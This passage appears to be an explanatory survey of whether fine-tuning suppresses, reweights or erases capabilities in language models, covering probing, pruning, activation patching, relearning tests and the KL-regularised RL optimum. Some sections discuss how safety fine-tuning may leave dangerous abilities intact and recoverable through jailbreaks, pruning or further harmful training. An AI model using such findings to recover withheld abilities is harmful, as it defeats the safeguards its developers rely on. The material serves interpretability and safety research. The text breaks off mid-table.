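# Whether fine-tuning suppresses or merely reweights learned capabilities in neural networks

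## What the question means and how it is tested

Fine-tuning means further training a neural network that has already learned from a large body of data. Developers use it, for example, to turn a general language model into a chat assistant or to stop a model from giving dangerous advice. After fine-tuning, a network often stops doing something it did before, and researchers disagree about what has happened to the underlying ability.

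In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on passages of English and French, then on English alone, after which it stopped writing French. Four kinds of change could explain this. In suppression, a component learned during the English-only training blocks French, while everything needed to write it stays in place. In reweighting, the network keeps both languages but becomes far more likely to use English. A third possibility is that the network still stores what it learned about French but no longer attends to the words that would trigger its retrieval. In erasure, the internal representations that supported French disappear.

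Someone who reads only the model's output sees English in every case. People can distinguish the cases by training the model further, changing the prompt or intervening on its internals. The difference matters most when developers wanted to remove an ability, such as giving instructions for making a weapon.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it, across a very large and varied collection of text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes this as adjusting the network's weights, the numbers that govern its computation, to maximise the sum of log P(next token | all earlier tokens) over the text. The resulting model is called the base model.

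Fine-tuning starts from those weights. *WildTrace* (2026) describes its three main forms. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same next-token objective to example responses, raising the probability of a good response to a given prompt. Direct preference optimisation uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a reward function scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. One common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, samples several responses to a question and rates each against the rest of the group. The English-only training was the simplest kind of supervised fine-tuning, next-token prediction on narrower text.

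All of these objectives depend only on the model's outputs, so any internal change that produces the right probabilities satisfies them, whether it blocks an old ability, bypasses it or destroys it. The small size of fine-tuning updates is a weak reason to expect old abilities to survive. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, describe the usual practice as a learning rate one to three orders of magnitude below that of pretraining. Each update therefore moves the weights only a little, though many updates can add up to a large change.

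### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the running internal state at each position as a shared channel, the residual stream. Every component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back to it. If h is the state on entry to a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling,

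h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

and h″ passes to the next layer. After the last layer the network converts the state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.

Attention moves information between positions. A layer contains several attention heads, and each head computes a query q for the current position and a key k and a value v for every position it can attend to. It weights each value in proportion to exp(q·k/√d), where d is the length of the query vector, and adds a transformed version of the weighted sum to the residual stream. The weights sum to one, so more attention to one position leaves less for the others.

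Feed-forward layers work on one position at a time. Each multiplies the state h by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function σ and multiplies by a second matrix, giving W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. Barez and colleagues describe these layers as transforming information and, often, retrieving facts. In their account, when a model completes "The capital of France is", attention carries information about "France" to the end of the sentence, and feed-forward layers supply much of the link to "Paris".

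A feature is a direction in the network's internal activity that represents a concept, such as "this text is in French". A circuit is a set of components that together carry out one task. Because the components' outputs are added together in the residual stream, a small new component can in principle cancel an older one's output without changing the older component itself.

### Behaviour and capability

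Behaviour is what a network outputs on given inputs. A capability is a computation the network can carry out on some range of inputs, whether or not its output shows it. Cognitive scientists have long distinguished performance from competence in a similar way, and *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) applies the distinction to language models. In its example, a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries may fail to do so in a badly lit room without having lost the ability. For the same reason, as Barez and colleagues note, tests of behaviour can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent.

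Jain and colleagues make the notion precise. They split each input x into a part that indicates the task and a part d that holds the data, as in "count the letter a" followed by a string of letters. Let f be the function that takes the data to the right answer. The network M has the capability if, for every input with that task marker, there is some layer l at which

Readₗ(M(x)) = f(d)

where Readₗ is a linear readout, essentially a weighted sum of the activity at that layer. An answer that the network works out halfway up the stack and then overwrites still counts. The definition also ties a capability to a domain: an 8-bit adder can add, but only 8-bit numbers. Jain and colleagues call the definition idealised and do not expect every capability of a pretrained model to fit it.

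In practice, researchers find a readout by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some piece of information from internal activity. A more basic objection, which Belinkov (2021) raises in *Probing Classifiers*, is that the network itself may never use what the probe finds. A layer might carry enough information about French for a probe to tell masculine nouns from feminine ones, even though no later component can use that information to produce a sentence. Writing a paragraph also has no single right answer that a readout could recover.

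Harding and Sharadin propose instead that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The two definitions can lead to different conclusions in exactly the cases under dispute. Suppose a model keeps all its representations of French, but nobody can find a setting in which it writes any French. The capability may well remain under the readout definition, but under Harding and Sharadin's definition the answer depends on what counts as trying.

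### Same output, different mechanism

Suppression and reweighting are easy to confuse because both lower a probability. If a base model is equally likely to open a passage in English or French, and fine-tuning adds a component that subtracts 10 from the score of every French opening, the odds of French fall by a factor of e¹⁰, to about 1 in 22,000.

Now suppose that reinforcement learning does the work, with a penalty for straying from the base model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the distribution at which such training aims:

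q(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)) / Z

Here p(x) is the base model's probability for a text x, r(x) is the reward scaled by the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. If the reward is 10 higher for every English text than for every French one, the odds of French are again about 1 in 22,000. Sampling from the two models would not distinguish them, however many samples were drawn.

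The two networks may differ greatly inside. The first has a part that blocks French, while the second may have no such part, only many weights that now favour English slightly more. The formula can't distinguish between these mechanisms because it specifies only the output probabilities, which a network could produce through one blocking component or many small shifts. It does imply that any text with nonzero probability in the base model keeps a nonzero probability at the optimum, as long as the reward is finite.

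Stored knowledge can also go unused because the model pays too little attention to the relevant part of a question. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, consider questions that combine a subject, such as a person's name, with a relation, such as occupation. If fine-tuning reduces attention to the name, the model may give a generic answer like "actor", even though its weights still link the name to the correct occupation. If fine-tuning had erased the knowledge, that link would no longer be in the weights.

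The predictions below are for pure cases. "Control" means a comparable network that never had the ability.

| Explanation | Probe | Removing a few components | Changed prompt | Relearning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Succeeds, at least in layers before the block acts | The ability returns | The ability returns if the prompt does not set off the block | Much faster than the control |
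| Reweighting | Succeeds | Little return, since no single part does the blocking | The ability returns if the prompt favours it strongly enough | Much faster than the control |
| Attention loss | Succeeds at the subject's position; may fail where the answer forms | The ability returns only if a few attention heads cause the loss | The ability returns if the prompt draws attention back to the subject | Faster than the control; training on other facts may also help |
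| Erasure | Does no better than on the control | No return | No return | No faster than the control |

A probe or a relearning test can distinguish erasure from the other explanations but does little to distinguish suppression from reweighting. Removing components is the most direct test of that difference. Real networks may also mix the cases. If fine-tuning first blocks an ability and then gradually erases it, a relearning test run during the erasure will show an intermediate speed, as would partial erasure without a block.

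### The tests and their weaknesses

To run a probe, researchers freeze the network, record its activity on many inputs and train the classifier on the recordings. The main weakness of probing is the one Belinkov raises against the readout definition, that success shows a correlation but not whether the network uses the information. The probe may also learn the task itself instead of detecting what the network has learned. To check for this, Belinkov describes training the same probe on random labels and subtracting the resulting score from the real one. Networks with random weights provide another baseline, because probes recover a surprising amount even from them.

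Pruning deletes weights or neurons by setting them to zero. Jain and colleagues look for the parts whose removal most reduces the error on the old task. If deleting a handful brings the ability back, they infer that fine-tuning added a wrapper, a small, localised change that transforms the output of an otherwise unchanged capability. Because the old task guides the search, choosing what to delete is a mild form of training and could build some of the ability instead of uncovering it, so researchers should run the same search on a control network. A failed search is also hard to interpret, since other components sometimes make up for a missing one. Barez and colleagues mention this "hydra effect" among the limits on interventions.

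Activation patching replaces a component's output instead of deleting it, as pruning does. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines it as overwriting part of a network's activity in one run with activity saved from a run on a different input. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter copies the activity at one layer and position from the first run into the second. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activity was enough to cause the difference. To study fine-tuning, the experimenter can copy activity from the base model into the fine-tuned model on the same prompt.

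In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) use a simple case to show why patching one place at a time can miss interactions. Suppose a component with output a feeds a later one with output b, so that b = ma + c in an undisturbed run. Suppose also that the final score contains the extra term (a − a₀)(b − ma − c), where a₀ is the normal value of a. Patching only a leaves this term at zero because b still equals ma + c, and patching only b leaves it at zero because a stays at a₀. The term is nonzero only when a differs from a₀ and b differs from ma + c. To produce both differences, the experimenter has to control both places at once, either by patching them together or, unless m is zero, by patching a while holding b at its normal value. The choice of metric and the way of corrupting the input can also change the conclusion, according to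 *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023).

Changing the prompt is the easiest test and needs no access to the weights. An experimenter might rephrase the request, add worked examples or try a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals. Harding and Sharadin treat such changes as altering how a capability is elicited, not the capability itself. They warn that a prompt can produce a right answer by coincidence. For example, a model instructed to output 57 whatever the question will get 23 + 34 right without adding. A prompt full of French raises a similar doubt, because the model could copy words from it. If every prompt tried fails, a better one may still exist.

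In the relearning test, researchers retrain a network on an ability it has lost and compare how fast it learns with how fast a control does. The idea goes back to the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who found that people relearn seemingly forgotten material faster than they first learned it. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, apply it to speech-recognition models switched from one language to another. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, defines the comparison precisely for single facts. Let L(u) be the log-odds of the right answer after u training updates. The gain is L(u) − L(0), and the savings are the gain of the network that once learned the fact minus the gain of the control, averaged over several points early in retraining. Subtracting L(0) corrects for the networks' different starting points, though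 a network that starts higher might still improve at a different rate.

The interpretation of fast relearning depends on the control. A network may relearn a fact quickly because the name, the possible answers or the form of the question are familiar, even if it retains nothing of the fact itself. Zhou therefore gives the control the same exposure to names, answers and formats without ever stating the fact, and trains another network on a wrong answer to the same question. Plantinga and colleagues add a control that first learned a related language, because a model that had learned Spanish would probably learn French quickly even if it had never learned French before.

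## The suppression view, on which a small component covers intact capabilities

The suppression view took its present form in 2023, when Jain and colleagues proposed that a fine-tuned network usually solves its new task by reusing an old capability and correcting the result.

On this view, the old capability computes a function f of the data d, and the fine-tuned network outputs g(f(d)), where g is a simple transformation. Jain and colleagues call g a wrapper when they can trace it to particular neurons or layers, often in the second half of the network. Removing the wrapper should leave f(d), the old answer.

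An old capability f is relevant to a new task if some function g makes g(f(d)) correct for every fine-tuning example d. It is strongly relevant if the same g also works on every other input the task could include, and weakly relevant if g fails on some of those inputs. For the task of continuing a film review in the same tone, recognising sentiment is strongly relevant. Spotting negative words is only weakly relevant, because "not bad" contains two of them and expresses approval. If the fine-tuning data are narrow, both capabilities may fit every example, and the training signal then doesn't favour the one that generalises.

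### The counting experiment

Jain and colleagues trained a small six-layer transformer, with about 3 million parameters, on strings of letters generated by a formal grammar. A marker at the start of each input specified a task, such as counting the letter a in the last 40 positions. In pretraining, the network learned to count a, b and c and do several other tasks. The researchers then fine-tuned it only on counting b.

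They also planted a shortcut in some of the fine-tuning data, where the count of b was always one more than the count of a. A network that can already count a then needs only g(n) = n + 1. Given a string with seven a's and eight b's, it counts the a's, adds one and answers correctly. On an ordinary string with seven a's and three b's, it wrongly answers eight. Counting a is therefore weakly relevant to counting b.

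Whether the network took the shortcut depended on its pretraining. In one version, 99.9% of the counting questions in pretraining were about a and 0.1% were about b. After fine-tuning, this network did well only on strings that kept the planted relation, and its accuracy collapsed when it had to count a. A network that had often counted b in pretraining avoided the shortcut if some of the fine-tuning strings broke the relation.

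The first network seemed, from its output, to have forgotten how to count a. Jain and colleagues pruned it to find out whether it had. Setting a weight w to zero changes the loss L by roughly −w·∂L/∂w, so removing a weight with a large positive value of w·∂L/∂w should lower the loss. They computed this score for each neuron, using the loss on counting a, and deleted the highest-scoring neurons in one step. After fine-tuning at a hundredth of the average pretraining learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons was enough to restore the count of a.

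Accuracy on the new task fell at the same time. This makes the result more convincing, because a search guided only by the old task would not be expected to select the neurons the shortcut depended on unless those neurons were blocking performance on the old task.

Linear probes could also still read the count of *a* from the fine-tuned network's layers, about as well as from the pretrained network's. But the experiment's design favours the suppression view, because a network that answers by adding one to the count of *a* still has to count *a*, so the new task itself encourages preserving the old capability. A model trained to refuse a request doesn't need the knowledge it withholds in order to refuse.

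A harsher version of the experiment reduced this advantage. Jain and colleagues trained networks to give the count of b when the marker indicated the count of a, which penalized the old answer. Probes could still recover the count of a in most settings, and the networks still relearned the old task faster than the controls.

The relearning speeds in the main experiment varied a good deal. The control was a network pretrained to count b and then trained to count a.

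| Network | Updates needed to count a well |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, with a strongly relevant capability available | 100 to 1,000 |
| Fine-tuned, with only a weakly relevant capability available | About 3,000 |
| Control | 4,500, and only at the larger learning rate |

The advantage is large in the first row and modest in the second, but the second is the case where Jain and colleagues propose a wrapper. When the network already knew how to count b, they say fine-tuning amplifies its use of that capability, which is closer to reweighting than to suppression. Their experiments therefore support the survival of old capabilities in more cases than they support the existence of a wrapper.

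### Stories without twists

Counting has one right answer, and the shortcut was artificial. Jain and colleagues also ran a test on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by language models. They pretrained 91-million-parameter models to write stories with requested features, such as dialogue, foreshadowing or a plot twist, then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists.

The first method, filtering, removed every story with a twist from the training data. The second, filtering with randomisation, also added the request for a twist to stories that had none, so that the model learned to disregard the request. The third, filtering with mix and match, replaced the request for foreshadowing with a request for a twist, which taught the model to respond to requests for a twist with foreshadowing.

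The researchers then retrained all the models on stories with twists. As a control, they gave the same training to a model whose pretraining data contained no twists. They used a separate classifier, 92% accurate on held-out stories, to detect whether each generated story had a twist.

| Method | Learning rate in fine-tuning | Before retraining | 30 updates | 300 updates | 3,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
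| Filtering | Larger | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtering with randomisation | Larger | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtering with mix and match | Larger | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Filtering | Smaller | 69% | 88% | 75% | 94% |
| Filtering with randomisation | Smaller | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Filtering with mix and match | Smaller | 50% | 81% | 62% | 81% |
| Control that never saw twists | None | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

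Filtering alone barely suppressed twists, so its high scores after 30 updates show little about recovery. The randomised models are the fairest comparison because they and the control both started with twists in 12% of stories. After 300 updates, the randomised models had reached 69% and 81%, and the control 44%. By 3,000 updates the control had caught up, although its loss on stories with twists never fell as low as the fine-tuned models' loss.

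The percentages are also noisy. All but one match a multiple of one sixteenth, which suggests that each may be based on only about 16 stories. The loss curves are stronger evidence and are consistent with the table, since the fine-tuned models' loss dropped within 30 to 300 updates.

Probes gave a similar result. They could detect whether a story contained a twist nearly as well in the fine-tuned models as in the original, and much better than in the control. A model probably needs to be able to recognise a twist in order to write one, but the two abilities are not the same.

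### When the old capability does change

Jain and colleagues found clear limits to their account, most of them related to the learning rate. They saw these limits most clearly in networks built with Tracr, a library that compiles a short program into a transformer's weights, so that researchers know exactly what the network computes before fine-tuning.

Jain and colleagues took a compiled network that counted a's and fine-tuned it to count b's. When every fine-tuning example contained a planted relation and the learning rate was 0.001, the network answered 94.3% of questions correctly on strings that kept the relation and 2.2% on strings that did not. It had not learned to count b's, and it still attended to the a's. In networks fine-tuned on the planted relation, deleting a single weight could raise accuracy at counting a's by over 60%.

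At a learning rate of 0.01 and without the planted relation, the network began to attend to the b's but still attended to the a's. Retraining at a very low rate could still restore the old count. This no longer worked after fine-tuning at 0.1, and Jain and colleagues concluded that such large updates had damaged the capability itself.

Another compiled network sorted letters and output the one at a given rank. Fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.0001 left the sorting intact and changed only which rank the network read out, much as a wrapper would. At rates of 0.001 and 0.01, fine-tuning could distort the sorting.

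The trained counting networks had a similar limit. Probes lost some of the count of "a" when the capability was weakly relevant and fine-tuning used the larger of the two learning rates, a tenth of the pretraining average. Fine-tuning usually uses small rates, but the wrapper still seems to result from training that has little room to change anything deeper.

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) tested that condition directly in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, using a toy network that compressed 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructed them. They trained it to stop reporting one feature, B, but keep reporting the other 15. In one version they froze the encoder, which does the compressing, so that only the output stage could change. After this training, the network scored 0.505 at distinguishing inputs with B from inputs without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Restoring a single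 number in the output stage, B's bias, raised the score to 0.815.

When the encoder trained at the same rate as the output stage, restoring the bias left the score at 0.501. The score of a linear probe on the compressed state fell from 0.867 to 0.511. More flexible predictors could still find traces of B, so some information remained, but there was no small component whose removal would restore the capability. Samanta and colleagues also found that training only the other 15 outputs could weaken B, because B's signal interferes with features that share the same compressed space. A network short of space may therefore lose a capability that its training does not explicitly penalise.

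### Safety fine-tuning and the null space

Safety fine-tuning trains a model to refuse dangerous requests while still answering ordinary ones. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied what this training adds to the weights. Their synthetic task paired an operation, like "design", with an object, like "bicycle" or "bomb". Neither part was unsafe alone, so the network had to judge the combination. They compared supervised training, direct preference optimisation and an unlearning method that raises the probability of safe responses and lowers that of unsafe ones.

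Let ΔW be the change that safety fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix W. The study examined which inputs ΔW responds to and the directions of its output. A two-dimensional example shows why both matter.

Let W have rows (1, 1) and (0, 0). Represent a safe request by the vector s = (1, 0) and an unsafe one by u = (0, 1). Then

Ws = (1, 0) and Wu = (1, 0)

The layer gives both requests the same output, as though it detected only that each is a request for a design. The second coordinate of the output is zero for every input, so the direction (0, 1) lies in the null space of Wᵀ, the set of directions at right angles to every output of W.

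Now let safety fine-tuning add a matrix ΔW with rows (0, 0) and (0, 3). The outputs become

(W + ΔW)s = (1, 0) and (W + ΔW)u = (1, 3)

The safe request gives the same result as before. The unsafe request keeps its old first coordinate and gains a second one, which later layers can use as a signal to refuse. The original weights produce no output in this second direction, but they do respond to the unsafe input, and that response remains in the first coordinate.

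Real weight matrices seldom have outputs that are exactly zero in some direction, so Jain and colleagues looked for directions in which W produces very little output. In the last two layers of the synthetic network, the output of ΔW lay mostly in such directions, much more than that of an update from ordinary instruction training. ΔW also acted mainly on unsafe inputs and had almost no effect on safe ones. Jain and colleagues then replaced W with W + αΔW and varied α. In the example, the unsafe output becomes (1, 3α) while the safe output stays at (1, 0). Raising α also pushed safe and unsafe inputs further apart in the synthetic network. For supervised training, the weakest of the three methods, raising α above 1 substantially strengthened refusals without harming performance on safe inputs.

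This is close to what the suppression view predicts, which is a selective addition to weights that otherwise function as before. Research on preference training and toxic text describes a similar bypass. But the measurements concern where the update writes and do not establish that the network still computes the dangerous answer in later layers. The refusal signal might prevent that computation, leaving the ability unused on those inputs but still available.

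The study found similar patterns in the openly available language models Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. It compared each pretrained model with its chat version, so the differences include everything chat training taught, not just safety. The evidence for a change specific to safety therefore comes mainly from the synthetic network.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a change in five Llama and Qwen models and did not find it. They took the strongest directions in the weight change from alignment training, then fine-tuned the models further on either mathematics problems or harmful responses. If those directions were specific to safety, harmful training should have used them more than mathematics training did, but it did not. Keeping only the part of a new update that lay in these directions raised both mathematical ability and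 harmfulness more than keeping the part that lay in random directions. Removing these directions from an update trained on a mixture of the two kinds of data lowered both measures.

The two results are partly compatible, because an update could respond mostly to unsafe inputs and still write into directions that matter for other learning. The findings about internal activity are harder to reconcile. Jain and colleagues found separate clusters for safe and unsafe inputs, while Ponkshe and colleagues found that activity for the two kinds of input overlaps. One possible reason is that the clusters came from activity averaged over the response, which differs between refusing and answering regardless of how the model represented the request.

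### Tests in larger models

It is tempting to treat any fine-tuned model as the old model plus an addition. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, showed that this description is always exact. If x is the state entering a layer, the fine-tuned layer's output is

F_tuned(x) = F_base(x) + [F_tuned(x) − F_base(x)]

Scaling the bracketed part changes how a model behaves. In Llama 2 13B, for instance, increasing it by 25% raised agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. But the equation would also hold if fine-tuning had destroyed a capability, because the bracketed part would then cancel the base layer's contribution. The suppression view is correct only if the bracketed part is simple and, for a wrapper, confined to a few places.

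Real fine-tuning updates look more or less simple depending on the measure. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) examines singular values, which give the strength of each independent direction in a weight update. In real updates, 97% of directions have at least 1% of the strength of the strongest, compared with 99.6% in pure noise. Stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square, gives little weight to weak directions and is 4.5 times lower for real updates than for noise. Real updates are therefore more concentrated than noise, but their strongest direction still accounts for only 4.2% of the sum of squares.

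A small fraction of a model's weights can account for most of a new skill. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) cites earlier work in which copying about 0.01% of a fine-tuned model's parameters into the base model recovered more than 95% of the fine-tuned performance. This result does not show whether those weights also suppress an old skill.

The speed of some forgetting suggests that a small component is covering an intact capability. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) reports a controlled test in which accuracy on an old task collapsed within 150 updates of training on a new one. Retraining on half of the old data brought accuracy on the other half back to nearly 100%, or to 96% when the retraining began at the end of the new task. Since the retraining did not include the facts in the test half, the model must have retained them.

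Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that a small part of the weight change from fine-tuning hid known facts in OLMo 2 1B, a public language model with about a billion parameters. They fine-tuned the model on documents about invented people, and its recall of facts it had known dropped when it had learned almost none of the new ones. Subtracting the single strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix of the transformer layers largely removed the drop. Subtracting a random direction of the same size made no difference.

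Palit and colleagues trace the collapse to the new answers, which came from a part of the vocabulary that the old facts did not use. Early in training, every new example pushed the internal states towards that part of the vocabulary. The push also reached the states for old questions, so the new answers began to score higher than the old ones whatever the question was. In a smaller transformer trained from scratch, they could subtract this shared shift from the output scores directly, and the collapse disappeared.

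This is the best evidence for suppression in a pretrained language model. The suppressing change is simple, with one direction per matrix, but it is not a wrapper in the original sense because it runs through every layer. It also does not explain everything, since a slower loss of individual facts remained after the edit and grew with further training.

Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, describe a case where the old pathway survives with nothing covering it. They studied Laya, a model with 421 million parameters that chooses between options, each with a name and a description. When they moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, the released model followed the name 53% of the time. Fine-tuning on data that included misplaced names cut this to 11%.

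In the model's other versions, the name influenced the decision mainly through attention in a few middle layers. The researchers therefore blocked attention to the descriptions in the retrained model, and it went back to following the name in 56% to 58% of cases. The old pathway was still intact, but a stronger one had been overriding it. Its survival is not very surprising, because most of the fine-tuning examples still paired each name with the right description, so the names remained useful.

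Khan and colleagues did not find a small component responsible for the change. When they copied either half of the retrained model's layers into a sibling model that had never trained on misplaced names, that half alone produced about two thirds of the reduction in name-following. In another pair of models, the halves produced only 21% and 45%. Fine-tuning had strengthened the route from the descriptions throughout the network, enough for the descriptions to outweigh the names.

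## The reweighting view, on which fine-tuning shifts the odds among existing capabilities

On the reweighting view, an ability can disappear from a network's output without anything blocking it. A base model can respond to most prompts in several ways, and fine-tuning changes how often it uses each.

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, express this idea as a sum. If a model could apply capabilities c₁, c₂ and so on to an instruction i, the probability of a response x is

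P(x | i) = Σₙ P(x | cₙ) · P(cₙ | i)

Here P(cₙ | i) is the chance that the instruction activates a capability, and P(x | cₙ) is the chance that the capability produces the response. Pure reweighting changes only the chances of activation, while erasure damages what an active capability produces. Sun and colleagues credit a similar idea to Kotha and colleagues, who suggested that a model first infers which task it faces and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the tasks in the new data.

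### Deriving the size of the shift

For reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the base model, a formula gives the exact size of the shift at the optimum. Let p(x) be the base model's probability for a text x, q(x) the fine-tuned model's probability and r(x) the reward. Training maximises

J(q) = Σ q(x) r(x) − β · KL(q ‖ p)

The first term is the average reward. KL(q ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of q(x) log[q(x)/p(x)] over all texts. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise, and β sets the price of moving away from the base model. With β written out, the solution in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* is

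q*(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β[log q*(x) − log p(x) + log Z]. After substituting this into J, the terms in log p cancel, which leaves

J(q) = β log Z − β · KL(q ‖ q*)

Since log Z does not depend on q and the divergence is never negative, J is largest when q equals q*.

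For any two texts x and y, Z cancels as well:

log[q*(x)/q*(y)] = log[p(x)/p(y)] + [r(x) − r(y)]/β

Fine-tuning therefore shifts the log-odds between two texts by the difference in their rewards divided by β, whatever the odds were before. If all French texts earn one reward and all English texts earn a higher one, French becomes less likely overall, but French texts keep their probabilities relative to one another. This is pure reweighting, because the model writes French less often but just as well.

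### A worked example

Suppose a base model answers a question in French 20% of the time, so the odds of French are 0.25. Fine-tuning then gives French answers a reward 5β lower than the others. This divides the odds by e⁵, or about 148, reducing them to 0.0017 and the probability to about 0.17%. One French answer would then appear in about 600 samples, on average.

Suppose someone puts a page of French conversation before the question, and this multiplies the base model's odds of French by 1,000. The same factor raises the fine-tuned model's odds to 1.7, or a probability of about 63%.

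| Situation | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 20% | 0.17% |
| Question after the French conversation | 99.6% | 63% |
| Same, if fine-tuning penalised French by 12β after such conversations | 99.6% | 0.15% |

The 63% figure assumes that context and reward act independently, so that French loses the same 5β after the conversation as without it. The last row shows the result if developers anticipate the prompt and penalise French more heavily there. If the training data contain no such prompts, the result depends on how the network generalises, which the formula does not determine.

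Data from Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, allow a rough test of independence. They gave language models false claims, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball, which contradicted facts the models had learned. Some prompts made the claim in one terse sentence, and others in a coherent passage with supporting detail. The percentages below show how often each model followed the prompt before and after instruction tuning (fine-tuning to follow requests). The factors, calculated from those percentages, show how much tuning reduced the odds of following the prompt.

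| Model | Terse claim | Fall in odds | Coherent passage | Fall in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% to 26.3% | 5.8 times | 98.3% to 95.4% | 2.8 times |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5% to 22.0% | 6.4 times | 100% to 87.8% | No finite estimate |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% to 36.9% | 11 times | 99.7% to 99.2% | 2.7 times |

Pandere and colleagues conclude that the scepticism the models gain from tuning largely disappears when the false claim comes in a coherent passage. Much of this would be expected even if tuning lowered the odds of following a claim by the same factor in both formats, because the same fall in odds makes little difference to a percentage near 100. If the factors for terse claims had also applied to passages, the tuned Llama would have followed the passages 91% of the time and the tuned Gemma 97%.

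The match is only approximate. The odds fell less with passages than with terse claims in Llama and Gemma, but more in Qwen. The figures are also shares of prompts, not probabilities for a single prompt, and Gemma's change on passages is about four prompts out of 870. Context and tuning seem to combine roughly as the example assumes, but not reliably enough to predict a particular recovery.

### Where the formula stops applying

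The formula keeps every probability above zero, but some can become too small to matter in practice. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0 and β is 0.01, the odds of a wrong answer fall by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. Even a prompt that multiplies those odds by 1,000 makes no visible difference.

Dymetman notes that some developers drop the penalty. The best policy then puts all its probability on the texts with the highest reward, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. When the reward only separates correct answers from wrong ones, any mixture of correct answers scores equally well, so the objective does nothing to preserve the base model's variety.

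Keeping a very small penalty may not help either. As β shrinks, q* approaches the base model restricted to correct answers, but a real network may be unable to represent that distribution. Dymetman illustrates the problem with five possible outputs, three of them correct. One policy nearly keeps the base model's balance among the correct outputs and is right 93% of the time. Another is right 98% of the time but gives the same output 88% of the time. Once β is small enough, the second policy scores higher on the objective. Dymetman offers this as an explanation for models that become more accurate at reasoning through reinforcement learning but produce less varied outputs.

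Training can also stop before it reaches the optimum, which may leave the odds only partly shifted. Even near the optimum, the objective does little to preserve rare behaviours. In the worked example, q* leaves French at 0.17%. If a model never wrote French but otherwise matched q*, its J would be lower by only −β log(1 − 0.0017), or about 0.0017β. If the mechanisms for writing French decayed for some other reason, training would do little to restore them.

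Supervised fine-tuning has a different optimum because it trains the model to match the distribution of its training data. If the data omit a behaviour, its target probability is zero, however common it was in the base model. A network that turns finite scores into probabilities never reaches exactly zero, but no penalty stops the probability from approaching it. In the simplest case, each update adjusts the behaviour's log-odds directly, by an amount proportional to its remaining probability. That probability eventually falls roughly as one over the number of updates, so it keeps falling, but more and more slowly.

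Supervised training also seems to change more inside the network than reinforcement learning does. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares the two at the point where each performed best on a new task, and reports that reinforcement learning had kept 15.8 percentage points more of the base model's circuit. The result fits the difference between the two training objectives, but it does not establish that a penalty caused the gap.

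Most experiments cited for the reweighting view use supervised fine-tuning. They can show that old capabilities survive while others take their place, but they do not test the formula.

### The same circuits after fine-tuning

If fine-tuning only shifts the odds, the fine-tuned model should still use the base model's circuits. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) tested this in Llama-7B, an early language model, and three fine-tuned versions of it. The task was entity tracking, in which the model has to remember which object is in which box. A prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F", and ends with "Box F contains the", which the model has to complete. Guessing at random among the objects would be right 14% of the time.

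Prakash and colleagues patched individual paths through Llama-7B and found 72 attention heads that together reproduced the model's full accuracy. They then kept the same 72 heads in each fine-tuned model and replaced the output of each remaining head with its average.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Whole model | The 72 heads alone | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 100% |
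| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
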